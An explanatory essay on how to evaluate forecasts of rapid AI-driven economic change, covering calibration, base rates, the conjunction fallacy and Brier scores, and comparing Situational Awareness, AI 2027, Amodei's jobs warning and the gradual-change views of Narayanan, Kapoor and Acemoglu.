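# How to judge forecasts of rapid economic and market change from AI

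## What these forecasts claim and the basic tools for judging them

Since 2021, forecasters, investors and AI researchers have published detailed accounts of how artificial intelligence will change work, business and financial markets within a few years. Some are essays, such as Situational Awareness (2024). Others are stories with dated events, such as AI 2027 (2025), in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at every mental task, or the Citrini scenario, which describes a market crash. They disagree about the outcome, but most make claims about how much office work AI will do, how much computing power its makers will use, and what the companies that sell the chips will be worth.

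The claims about work mostly concern routine cognitive work, which is mental work that follows rules someone could spell out, such as bookkeeping, data entry or claims processing. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios. In one, accountants by late 2025 rely every day on AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) to reconcile financial statements. The same scenario includes the typical claim about computing power, or compute, that by mid-2026 developers train the largest public models with well over 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, more than 100 times the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Claims about chip companies usually concern Nvidia, the main seller of chips for AI. One investor's forecast, I/O Fund's *Here's Why Nvidia Stock Will Reach $10 Trillion Market Cap By 2030*, is about the company's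 market capitalisation, the share price multiplied by the number of shares. *Nvidia Could Become the World's First $10 Trillion Company on This Date* (Jadeja, 2026) discussed the same figure on 9 October 2026, when Nvidia's market capitalisation was $5.70 trillion. To reach $10 trillion by the end of 2030, Nvidia still had to gain about 75%, or roughly 14% a year.

Anyone can check a share price forecast against the actual price when the date arrives. It is harder to judge the forecast from a hit or a miss, because that depends on what kind of statement the author was making.

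### Scenarios, probability forecasts and projections

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has fixed definitions for the kinds of statements it makes about the future. Its *AR6 SYR Annex I* defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a coherent set of assumptions, and adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. Its *AR6 WGIII Annex I* defines a projection as a possible future path of some quantity, often produced by a model, which depends on assumptions that may or may not come true. A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance that Nvidia's market value passes $10 trillion before 2031.

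If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, that alone doesn't show the forecast was wrong, since events with a 30% chance happen regularly. Any error shows up over many forecasts. About three in ten of the events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen. Forecasters call this property calibration.

A projection can fail in two places. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the time horizon of leading models, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, extend that line at two speeds. At the seven-month pace, agents could carry out week-long pieces of a project by the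 late 2020s. At the faster pace of more recent data, they could do so by late 2026 or early 2027. At most one of these dates can be right, yet neither is a miscalculation. After a miss one has to ask whether the assumed pace held. If it did not, the assumption was wrong and the arithmetic was fine. If it did, and agents still could not do week-long work in real offices, then the test measured something other than what people cared about. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text and researchers checked and revised it, so it is better to treat it as a survey of other people's work than as new evidence.)

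A scenario fails if its assumptions contradict one another or if its events could not have followed from them, but not merely because something else happened. CFG gives each of its five scenarios two endings. In the accountants scenario, AI shares plunge in one ending, and shares of the top AI chipmaker jump 20% in the other. No share price could refute the pair, but the pair also doesn't indicate which ending is more likely.

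Most of the famous AI stories fall somewhere between these types. They are scenario forecasts, which are detailed, dated stories that their authors offer as plausible and, on the main points, often as close to their best guess. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They tried to write what they thought most likely on large matters such as timing, but on smaller ones they picked something specific and accepted that it was improbable. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals the story's AI systems end up with.

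The "most likely" year for an event can still be an unlikely one, and it can differ from the median forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. The most likely single year, the mode, is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that the event does not happen that year. The median, the date by which the event has even odds of having happened, is the end of 2029.

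The distribution behind AI 2027 had roughly this shape. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 before publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept the story's date because 2027 was still his mode and because changing it would have been annoying. Several newspapers later compared that mode with newer medians, which made the change of mind look larger than it was. The team objected in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they had never been confident of 2027. The complaint is fair, though putting a year in the title made the misreading more likely.

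### Capability, deployment and change in society

Forecasts also differ in what they predict. "AI taking over office work" can mean at least three things, which Sarma and colleagues separate into stages. The first is capability, when some AI system can do the task for the first time, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when firms build that ability into products and everyday work. The third is change in society, which begins when the effects become measurable at scale in productivity, labour markets or national security.

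The stages can be many years apart. A computer scientist might predict artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, while an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Sarma and colleagues point out that both may be right, because the first date is for capability and the second is for change in society.

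Some claims look much weaker, or at least different, once one asks which stage they belong to. In November 2023 Kokotajlo gave 2027 as his median date for 99% of fully remote jobs becoming automatable, according to the AI Futures Project. "Automatable" refers to what AI is capable of, so the forecast could come true even if no employer had replaced anyone.

The wording of a question can shift the answer by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median answer was 2047. For the "full automation of labour", the median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute this 69-year gap to the time deployment takes, and elsewhere to how the survey framed the question. Both probably contribute. Readers should check exactly what respondents were asked before comparing a date for "automation" with any other date.

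Share prices do not always follow this sequence. Investors pay for profits they expect, so a chip company's value can rise years before AI changes the labour market, and it can fall while the models keep improving. This means a forecaster may be wrong about share prices even after predicting all three stages correctly.

### Base rates and reference classes

There are two broad ways to estimate how likely a forecast is to come true. The first, often called the outside view, is to count how often the event happened in comparable past cases. The cases chosen are the reference class, and the share in which the event happened is the base rate. If 10 of 50 similar technologies had spread through most large firms within five years, the base rate would be 20%, and a reader could start from that estimate before knowing anything about AI. The second, often called the inside view, is to reason about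 how the change would happen, considering what the models can do, what they cost, who would buy them, and what stands in the way.

People who argue from mechanisms often see the forces pushing an event along more easily than the obstacles. Counting past cases guards against this, because their outcomes reflect the obstacles whether or not anyone listed them. But counting doesn't work for something really new, and it takes judgment to decide which past cases are similar enough to count.

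For AI, the choice of reference class can change the expected timescale from months to a generation. If AI is software, it can spread almost at once, because users need only an internet connection. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. If AI is a general-purpose technology, one that many industries eventually rebuild themselves around, the obvious precedent is electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories in which productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption.

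Part of this conflict arises because the two figures measure different things. The ChatGPT figure counts people who tried a product, which is the beginning of deployment, while the electricity figure measures output, which belongs to change in society. AI could match both precedents, with very fast sign-ups and slow productivity gains. The remaining dispute would be whether firms can reorganise faster around software than they did around electric motors, and a forecast that they can needs to explain how. Sarma and colleagues mention one argument for a shorter lag, which is that sufficiently capable AI systems might help with their own deployment, as electric motors could not.

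A third class, investment booms, bears less on whether the technology works than on whether its investors get their money back. The railway and telecoms booms both left useful networks behind and ruined many of their investors. A narrower class would contain only earlier AI booms, but those were far smaller. Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge, was the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom in expert systems (programs that applied hand-written rules), and it received about $500 million over a decade. Sarma and colleagues put large technology firms' yearly spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion, some 600 times Cyc's total. That could be a sign that investors now know something they did not know then, or a sign of how much they could lose, and the reference class does not settle which.

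Small reference classes deserve less trust than large ones, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough sense of how much less. It estimates the chance that an event happens in the next case as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of past cases and s is the number in which the event happened. If the event happened in none of 100 cases, the rule gives about 1%. If it happened in none of three, the rule gives 20%. Only a handful of general-purpose technologies have been on the scale of steam or electricity, so "it has never happened that fast" is some evidence against a forecast, but not much.

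A careful reader uses both methods, starting from a base rate and moving away from it as far as the evidence about the mechanism warrants. Suppose the base rate is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a new finding is three times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. The odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, so the forecast is still more likely to be wrong than right. When two sensible reference classes give very different base rates, it seems better to work through both and report the range than to pick the class that suits the conclusion.

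### Why a convincing story can be an unlikely one

The probability that every event in a scenario happens can never exceed the probability of the least likely one. This is the conjunction rule. Suppose a scenario has five steps: models learn to keep a company's books reliably, most large firms hand that job over to them, the savings raise profits, AI developers keep buying more compute, and one chip company keeps most of the sales. If each step has an 80% chance and the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of the whole scenario falls from 80% with one step to 64%, 51%, 41% and finally 33% as the others are added. The full scenario is therefore unlikely, even though each step is likely.

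Defenders of scenarios correctly reply that the steps are seldom independent. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists who studied how people judge probability, give the example of a student in the upper half of the class in mathematics, who is more likely than not to be in the upper half in physics too. Similarly, if AI does bookkeeping well, firms are more likely to adopt it, and if they adopt it, developers have more reason to buy chips. Suppose the first step has an 80% chance and each of four later steps has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has about a 65% chance. If the later steps were certain to follow the first, it would have an 80% chance, the highest possible.

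This reply works only if each 80% figure is the probability of that step taken alone. Often it is instead the probability of the step given that the earlier ones have happened, since someone reading a story in order tends to judge each part that way. Five such figures of 80% multiply to 33% however strongly the steps are correlated, because the figures already account for the correlation. So it helps to check which kind of figure an author means before raising the combined probability to allow for correlation.

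People, including professionals, are bad at applying the rule. Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second event requires the first, so it cannot be more probable. But the average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension, more than three times as high. Students made the same error when estimating the probability of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. Their estimates were 2.2% for such a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% for one that followed an earthquake in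 California.

Because these were separate groups, the longer version may have reminded its readers of a cause the others had not thought of, in which case the others lacked imagination but made no error of logic. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that this is unlikely to be the full explanation. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students to estimate both the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of these students, 65% gave the higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. In a related test, 58% of respondents thought it more probable that a man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age referred to a different, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%, so much of the error depended on the link between the two facts. Tversky and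 Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause is present, and that this higher number then influences their estimate for cause and effect together.

A well-written scenario explains what causes each event. These explanations make the story easier to believe, even though each added event can only lower the chance that all of it comes true.

An outcome can be much more likely than any one scenario that leads to it, because other scenarios may lead to it too. If three independent scenarios each have a 20% chance and all end with AI doing most bookkeeping, the chance that at least one of them comes true is 49%. Critics who multiply the probabilities of the steps in one scenario and then dismiss its conclusion are mistaken, because they ignore the other ways it could come about. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people who judge by scenarios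 tend to underrate outcomes that can happen in many different ways, such as the failure of a careful plan.

Writing down only the most likely event at each point would not solve this problem either. In the AXRP interview, Lifland imagines a very strange event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so a story built this way never includes it. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. A story made entirely of likely months is therefore rather unlikely as a whole, and too calm. In hindsight, Lifland thought AI 2027 probably had too few surprises, though he admitted that each one would have given critics more to attack.

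A scenario can be useful even if nobody expects it to happen exactly as written. Tversky and Kahneman allow that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability, but they object to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating that probability. Sarma and colleagues compare AI scenarios with military planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. This is a good reason to read a scenario and even prepare for it, but not to raise one's estimate that it will happen.

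### Scoring a forecast

Once a forecast has a probability attached, anyone can score it. The usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. In its common form for yes-or-no events it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that fails to happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1. Had the event happened, the score would have been 0.01. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, which makes a handy line for comparison. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for both outcomes, so its figures are twice as large.)

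A single score mostly reflects luck. A forecaster who says 90% ten times and is right nine times gets one score of 0.81 and nine of 0.01. The average is 0.09, which is a good record despite the one bad score. Squaring the error also removes any reward for false confidence. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21. One who says 90% to sound more decisive can expect 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%.

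A single scenario without probabilities can't be scored this way, because there is no p to put into the formula. Reading every sentence as a claim of 100% would be unfair to authors who say the details are guesses, and one wrong detail would earn the worst possible score. If the sentences are read as mere possibilities, no outcome could count against the authors. A critic can count how many events came true, but this gives safe and bold guesses equal credit, and the result depends on which sentences the critic includes. The author or a reader can fix this by picking out particular events and giving each one a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether it happened.

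As Sarma and colleagues observe, AGI is a one-time event, so nobody can have a record of getting its date right, and a good score on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to it. Forecasters can build a record fairly quickly on claims about chip revenue, data-centre spending or the share of firms that use AI for their accounts, because these can be checked every quarter or every year.

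## The case for rapid change

People who expect AI to change the economy within a few years usually extrapolate from measured trends in AI rather than start from base rates. The two best-known examples are Situational Awareness, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024, and AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Both forecasts depend on AI becoming able to do AI research, which they place around 2027.

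### Counting tenfold increases

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By his account, OpenAI's models went from the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-school student in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He estimates the inputs to that jump and to the next four years of development, and concludes that another jump of similar size is coming.

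Aschenbrenner measures AI progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the announcement of a talk he gave that September, lists his growth rates. Compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly 3.2. Algorithms improve at about the same rate, so each year developers need about a third of the compute for the same result. Multiplied together, the two gains increase "effective compute" about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He expects further gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or turning a chatbot into an agent.

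Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute grew by four and a half to six orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he expected three to six more by the end of 2027. He argues that models could then do the work of an AI researcher, and that hundreds of millions of copies could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At the rate he assumes, that progress would add another five orders of magnitude.

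The arithmetic is fine if the growth continues, but the step from compute to school years is weaker. The evidence for it, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a chapter-by-chapter digest, is that more effective compute has consistently produced better models for several years. That is a good reason to expect the next models to be better, but a much weaker reason to think 10,000 times more effective compute is enough for a model to replace a researcher, because nobody has a scale on which a preschooler, a student and a researcher are equal steps apart.

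Aschenbrenner's forecasts for computing and investment are bolder than his headline forecast about AGI, and easier to check because they give figures for specific years. He expected the largest training cluster, the set of linked chips that trains one model, to grow tenfold every two years. In 2026 it would have the equivalent of about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, cost tens of billions of dollars and draw one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In 2028 it would cost hundreds of billions and draw 10 gigawatts. By 2030 it would cost more than $1 trillion and draw 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of US electricity production. To explain who would pay, he projected that a company such as Google or Microsoft would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue around mid-2026, and that total AI investment would pass $1 trillion a year by 2027.

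### AI research that speeds itself up

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) relies more heavily on a feedback loop. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains its models above all to help with AI research. Better models speed up the research, which produces better models sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they threw out several complete drafts.

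The website version of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* measures how much AI speeds up AI research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. In the scenario, the multiplier for a fictional company called OpenBrain is 1.5 in early 2026, then 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress according to *AI 2027*. The other half comes from compute, which grows at its normal speed. So in June 2027, when algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI, overall progress is only about five times as fast.

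The loop takes off in March 2027, when OpenBrain builds a "superhuman coder", a system that does any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, and does it faster and more cheaply. The date comes largely from METR's time horizons, which since 2024 had been doubling every four months instead of every seven. If the trend kept accelerating, the AI Futures Project reasoned, by March 2027 models would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. (The original graph of this path contained an error, which the team corrected in December 2025.)

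In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume the new system makes coding about 100 times faster, but they estimate that algorithmic progress speeds up only fivefold. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. If coding took half of a project's time, speeding it up 100-fold would not quite double the project's pace. The fivefold estimate therefore depends on other gains as well, such as a company using its chips for its most promising experiments instead of switching them between teams while each one writes code.

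For each later stage, they estimate how long people alone would take to reach it with no increase in training compute, and how much AI would shorten that time. The table shows their median estimates.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Progress multiplier | Time to next milestone, people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no gap) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
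| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best person | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence, vastly better than people at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

The last column adds up to 118 years of human research, which takes nine months in the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation was a little slower, with a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence. Its 80% interval ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100, even assuming the superhuman coder arrived on schedule. For the final step, their interval for people working alone ran from 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast depends substantially on intuitive judgement, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. With intervals this wide, the medians show little more than what the two find plausible.

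The case still has some force. The people who build AI are software engineers and researchers, so AI companies can use a new model in their own work at once, without waiting for customers to reorganise. Even a multiplier far below 2,000 would bring forward the dates in every forecast that assumes research continues at its present pace.

### Money, power and jobs in AI 2027

The team published many figures, unlike most scenario authors. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects the following for the world's AI data centres and for the leading AI developer. The first row is in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing power as all the AI chips combined.

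| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips (H100 equivalents) | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Spending on AI data centres | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Power needed by AI data centres | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |
| Leading developer's revenue | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
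| Leading developer's compute cost | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |

The chip figures have the firmest basis. Dean derived them from the supply chain, assuming that average chips improve 1.35-fold a year and that production, limited by advanced packaging and fast memory, grows 1.65-fold, so the world's stock grows about 2.25-fold a year. The leading developer's share of that stock grows about 1.5-fold a year, so its compute grows 3.4-fold. The revenue figures depend much more on the story, since they assume customers will pay for AI systems that can take over a remote worker's job. In support, Dean cites the forecasting company FutureSearch, which found that growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue in about four years would be the fastest such rise ever, though in line with a trend towards faster ones.

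Anyone grading the forecast of OpenBrain's 2026 revenue has to choose between different figures. The AI Futures Project put it at $35 billion on the story's main page, while Dean put it at $45 billion. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives $55 billion, but that is an annualised rate, which for a fast-growing company will be higher than the year's total.

OpenBrain's value rises from $1 trillion by early 2026 to $2.5 trillion by the end of the year. The stock market gains 30% that year, led by OpenBrain, Nvidia and the firms that have been best at using AI assistants.

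In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story about superintelligence, the labour market changes less than one might expect. In late 2026 junior software engineers struggle to find work, while people who can manage teams of AIs do very well. By October 2027, AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Unemployment has risen by only one percentage point over the previous year, partly because AI has also created jobs, and economists still disagree about the effects. By then OpenBrain has an AI that is better than any person at AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues clearly think AI can become far more capable before the job statistics change much.

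### What AI company leaders forecast for white-collar jobs

The best-known forecast about jobs comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025) reported his view that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and that this could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk, and told AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming.

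No one can score the claim yet because its period runs until May 2030, and it may never be possible to score it fairly because it says "could" without giving a probability. The unemployment figure is the more testable half of the claim. Even 10% would have been more than double the US rate at the time.

Amodei repeated the warning in January 2026 in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, but Fortune (2026) reported in July that his framing had shifted considerably over the previous year. The same article described an essay by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. The two statements are compatible, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei was forecasting over a period that still had almost four years left. But a reader who had expected large job losses at the early end of the range should now expect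 them later or consider them less likely.

Amodei also has a financial interest in his forecast, because Anthropic looks more valuable if investors and customers believe that AI will soon do half of junior office work. His reply, as eWEEK quoted it, is that the makers of AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". Even if he is sincere, working on the product every day could bias him. But forecasting mass unemployment is an odd way to promote a company, since it invites regulation and public anger, and Anthropic let its chief economist publish evidence that pointed against the forecast.

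The two scenarios come from people with different incentives. Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund built around his views on AI, so he profits if he is right and can also profit if enough investors come to agree with him. Kokotajlo and his co-authors work for a non-profit and sell no models. They wrote that they had no desire to hype AI, though their reputations now depend on the subject staying urgent. These incentives don't show whether the forecasts are true, but they are a reason to rely more on the parts that outsiders can check, such as spending and revenue, than on what insiders report about their own productivity.

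### How the dates have moved

The AI 2027 team has revised its dates in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model did. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Kokotajlo wrote that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario," as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

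The team's forecasts then moved earlier again. It now forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines again and estimated that events had been moving at 70–90% of the story's speed. Brendan Halstead, a newer member of the team, gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

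The August update includes a method simple enough to check by hand. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo puts present uplift at 2, assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and guesses that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

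Counting from August 2026, that is about May 2028. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for present uplift because it was the low end of METR's result in a study that METR thought was biased downwards. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030. Changing the doubling time has a similar effect. If the gain doubled every ten months, the date would be early 2030 even with a present uplift of 2.

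The doubling time is also harder to estimate. The main evidence comes from two surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated their own uplift. Typical answers were 1.25 for one model and 4 for another about seven months later. Kokotajlo accepts that employees probably overestimate, and uses a longer doubling time than the surveys imply. The team also extrapolated from time horizons and from AI company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be better evidence if different people had chosen the inputs, since the team acknowledges that they may have unconsciously leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views.

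The team now forecasts these dates on the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the coding forecast behind the original story, had a similar condition and also excluded large catastrophes and serious supply chain disruptions. Anyone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely should expect later dates than the team publishes.

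The team now works directly on a slowdown. On 9 July 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors published AI 2040: Plan A, which the AI Futures Project subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". While preparing it, they changed their model to simulate policies that slow AI by reducing the compute available to developers. The change also somewhat lengthened the time they forecast between automated coding and superintelligence. Plan A is a recommendation, so the year in its title is not a new prediction to set beside 2027.

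### The premises that carry the weight

Both scenarios depend on the trends in compute and algorithms continuing. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at Aschenbrenner's rate, effective compute would take eight years to grow 10,000-fold instead of four, moving his date from 2027 to 2031. The delay would probably be longer in practice, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Part of the compute growth in AI 2027 also has to end fairly soon. Dean projects that the leading developer will use about 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027, with its share growing 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the developer would be using all of the world's AI compute four years later, and after that its compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

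The premise that AI can automate research matters most for superintelligence. Suppose AI learns to write all the code but never gets good at choosing experiments, so the multiplier stays at 5. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians, the remaining 118 years of human work would then take about 24 years, and superintelligence would arrive around 2050 instead of December 2027. Their estimates hold training compute fixed, so more of it would shorten the wait. Office work could still change a great deal in the meantime, because a model doesn't have to improve itself to process insurance claims. But AI would take over 25% of remote jobs later than it does in AI 2027, since the cheap AI worker that OpenBrain releases in July 2027 is a product of AI-automated research.

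Quick adoption by ordinary firms matters least for the research loop, at least at first, because the AI company uses its own AI for research. It matters more for funding compute. In Dean's projection, the leading developer spends $100 billion on compute in 2027 and takes in $140 billion. If customers adopted slowly and revenue stayed at the 2026 level of $45 billion, investors would have to cover a $55 billion gap that year for compute alone, or the company would have to buy less. Slow adoption could therefore weaken the compute trend too, and both premises would fail together.

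Amodei's forecast depends almost entirely on how quickly employers adopt AI. Half of entry-level office jobs can disappear by 2030 only if employers redesign the work, trust the results and stop hiring, all within five years of his interview. If they take fifteen years, unemployment could stay low past 2030 even if the models had long been able to do the work.

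## The case for gradual change

People who expect gradual change usually accept that AI models will keep improving. They argue that employers, regulators and professions take years to change how people work, however capable the models are. As evidence, they point to how long steam, electricity and computers took to change work. The best-known estimate from this side, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, is that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years.

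### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest statement of the case for gradual change. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it on 15 April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They see AI as a tool that people adopt, not as a separate, potentially superintelligent species, and they expect its effects to unfold over decades.

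Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, for a World Bank conference, divide the path from research to economic effect into four stages, each with its own example, measure and speed limits.

| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps users | Models that can do a task, but not reliably |
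| Early use | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Legal work shows why progress at one stage doesn't carry over to the next. A model can pass the bar exam, but as Narayanan puts it, "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day." A useful product has to find real cases without inventing any. Lawyers then have to learn when to trust it, and firms may have to change how they bill clients and train juniors. A better model mostly improves the product and does very little to change billing. Even full adoption might not add much, because both sides in a lawsuit could write twice as many documents and the court would still reach one verdict.

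Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back invention. Developers have already used the text on the internet, so models now need to learn from real-world use. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they had to learn this way. If he is right, an AI company can't get far ahead of the economy in the way AI 2027 describes. The argument is weaker for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check a model's answers, so the model can practise without customers.

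The two camps differ most over self-improving AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that an AI system can't remove the obstacles by improving its own design, because many of them lie outside the system. A footnote admits that the thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. Narayanan (2026) gave this condition more prominence in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. But he also said that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) kept the main claim that the speed of human and organisational change limits the pace more than AI capabilities do.

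This view is hard to score. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their central claim as almost a tautology, and they decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045. When the AI 2027 team asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be pretty much like 2025. That prediction has a date, but they didn't say how to measure "pretty much". They also say that disappointing models should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that breakthroughs should not make anyone less so, because the view concerns what happens after a capability exists. The relevant evidence is therefore about use and output, and a new benchmark record is nearly irrelevant unless it shows AI doing research on itself.

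### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu's paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, estimates the effect on total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that lets him add up small savings on individual tasks. If tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.5%. His estimate therefore has three inputs:

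ten-year TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

He puts the share of tasks exposed to AI at 19.9%, weighting tasks by pay. That figure comes from work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which tasks a language model could speed up substantially. He puts the share of those exposed tasks worth automating within ten years at 23%, based on a study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of whether computer vision would cost less than the workers it replaced. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks.

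The cost saving starts from two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer service, which together imply an average saving of 27% in labour costs. Labour is only a little over half of total costs in the industries concerned, so the total saving is 14.4%. The full calculation is:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

Acemoglu treats this as an upper limit. The experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with clear measures of success, and he expects smaller savings on harder ones, which lowers the estimate to about 0.53% over the decade. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* compares his annual figure of roughly 0.05%, which matches the lower estimate, with average US productivity growth of about 2% a year since 1947. His estimate for GDP is higher, at 1.1–1.6% over the decade, because firms also invest more when productivity rises.

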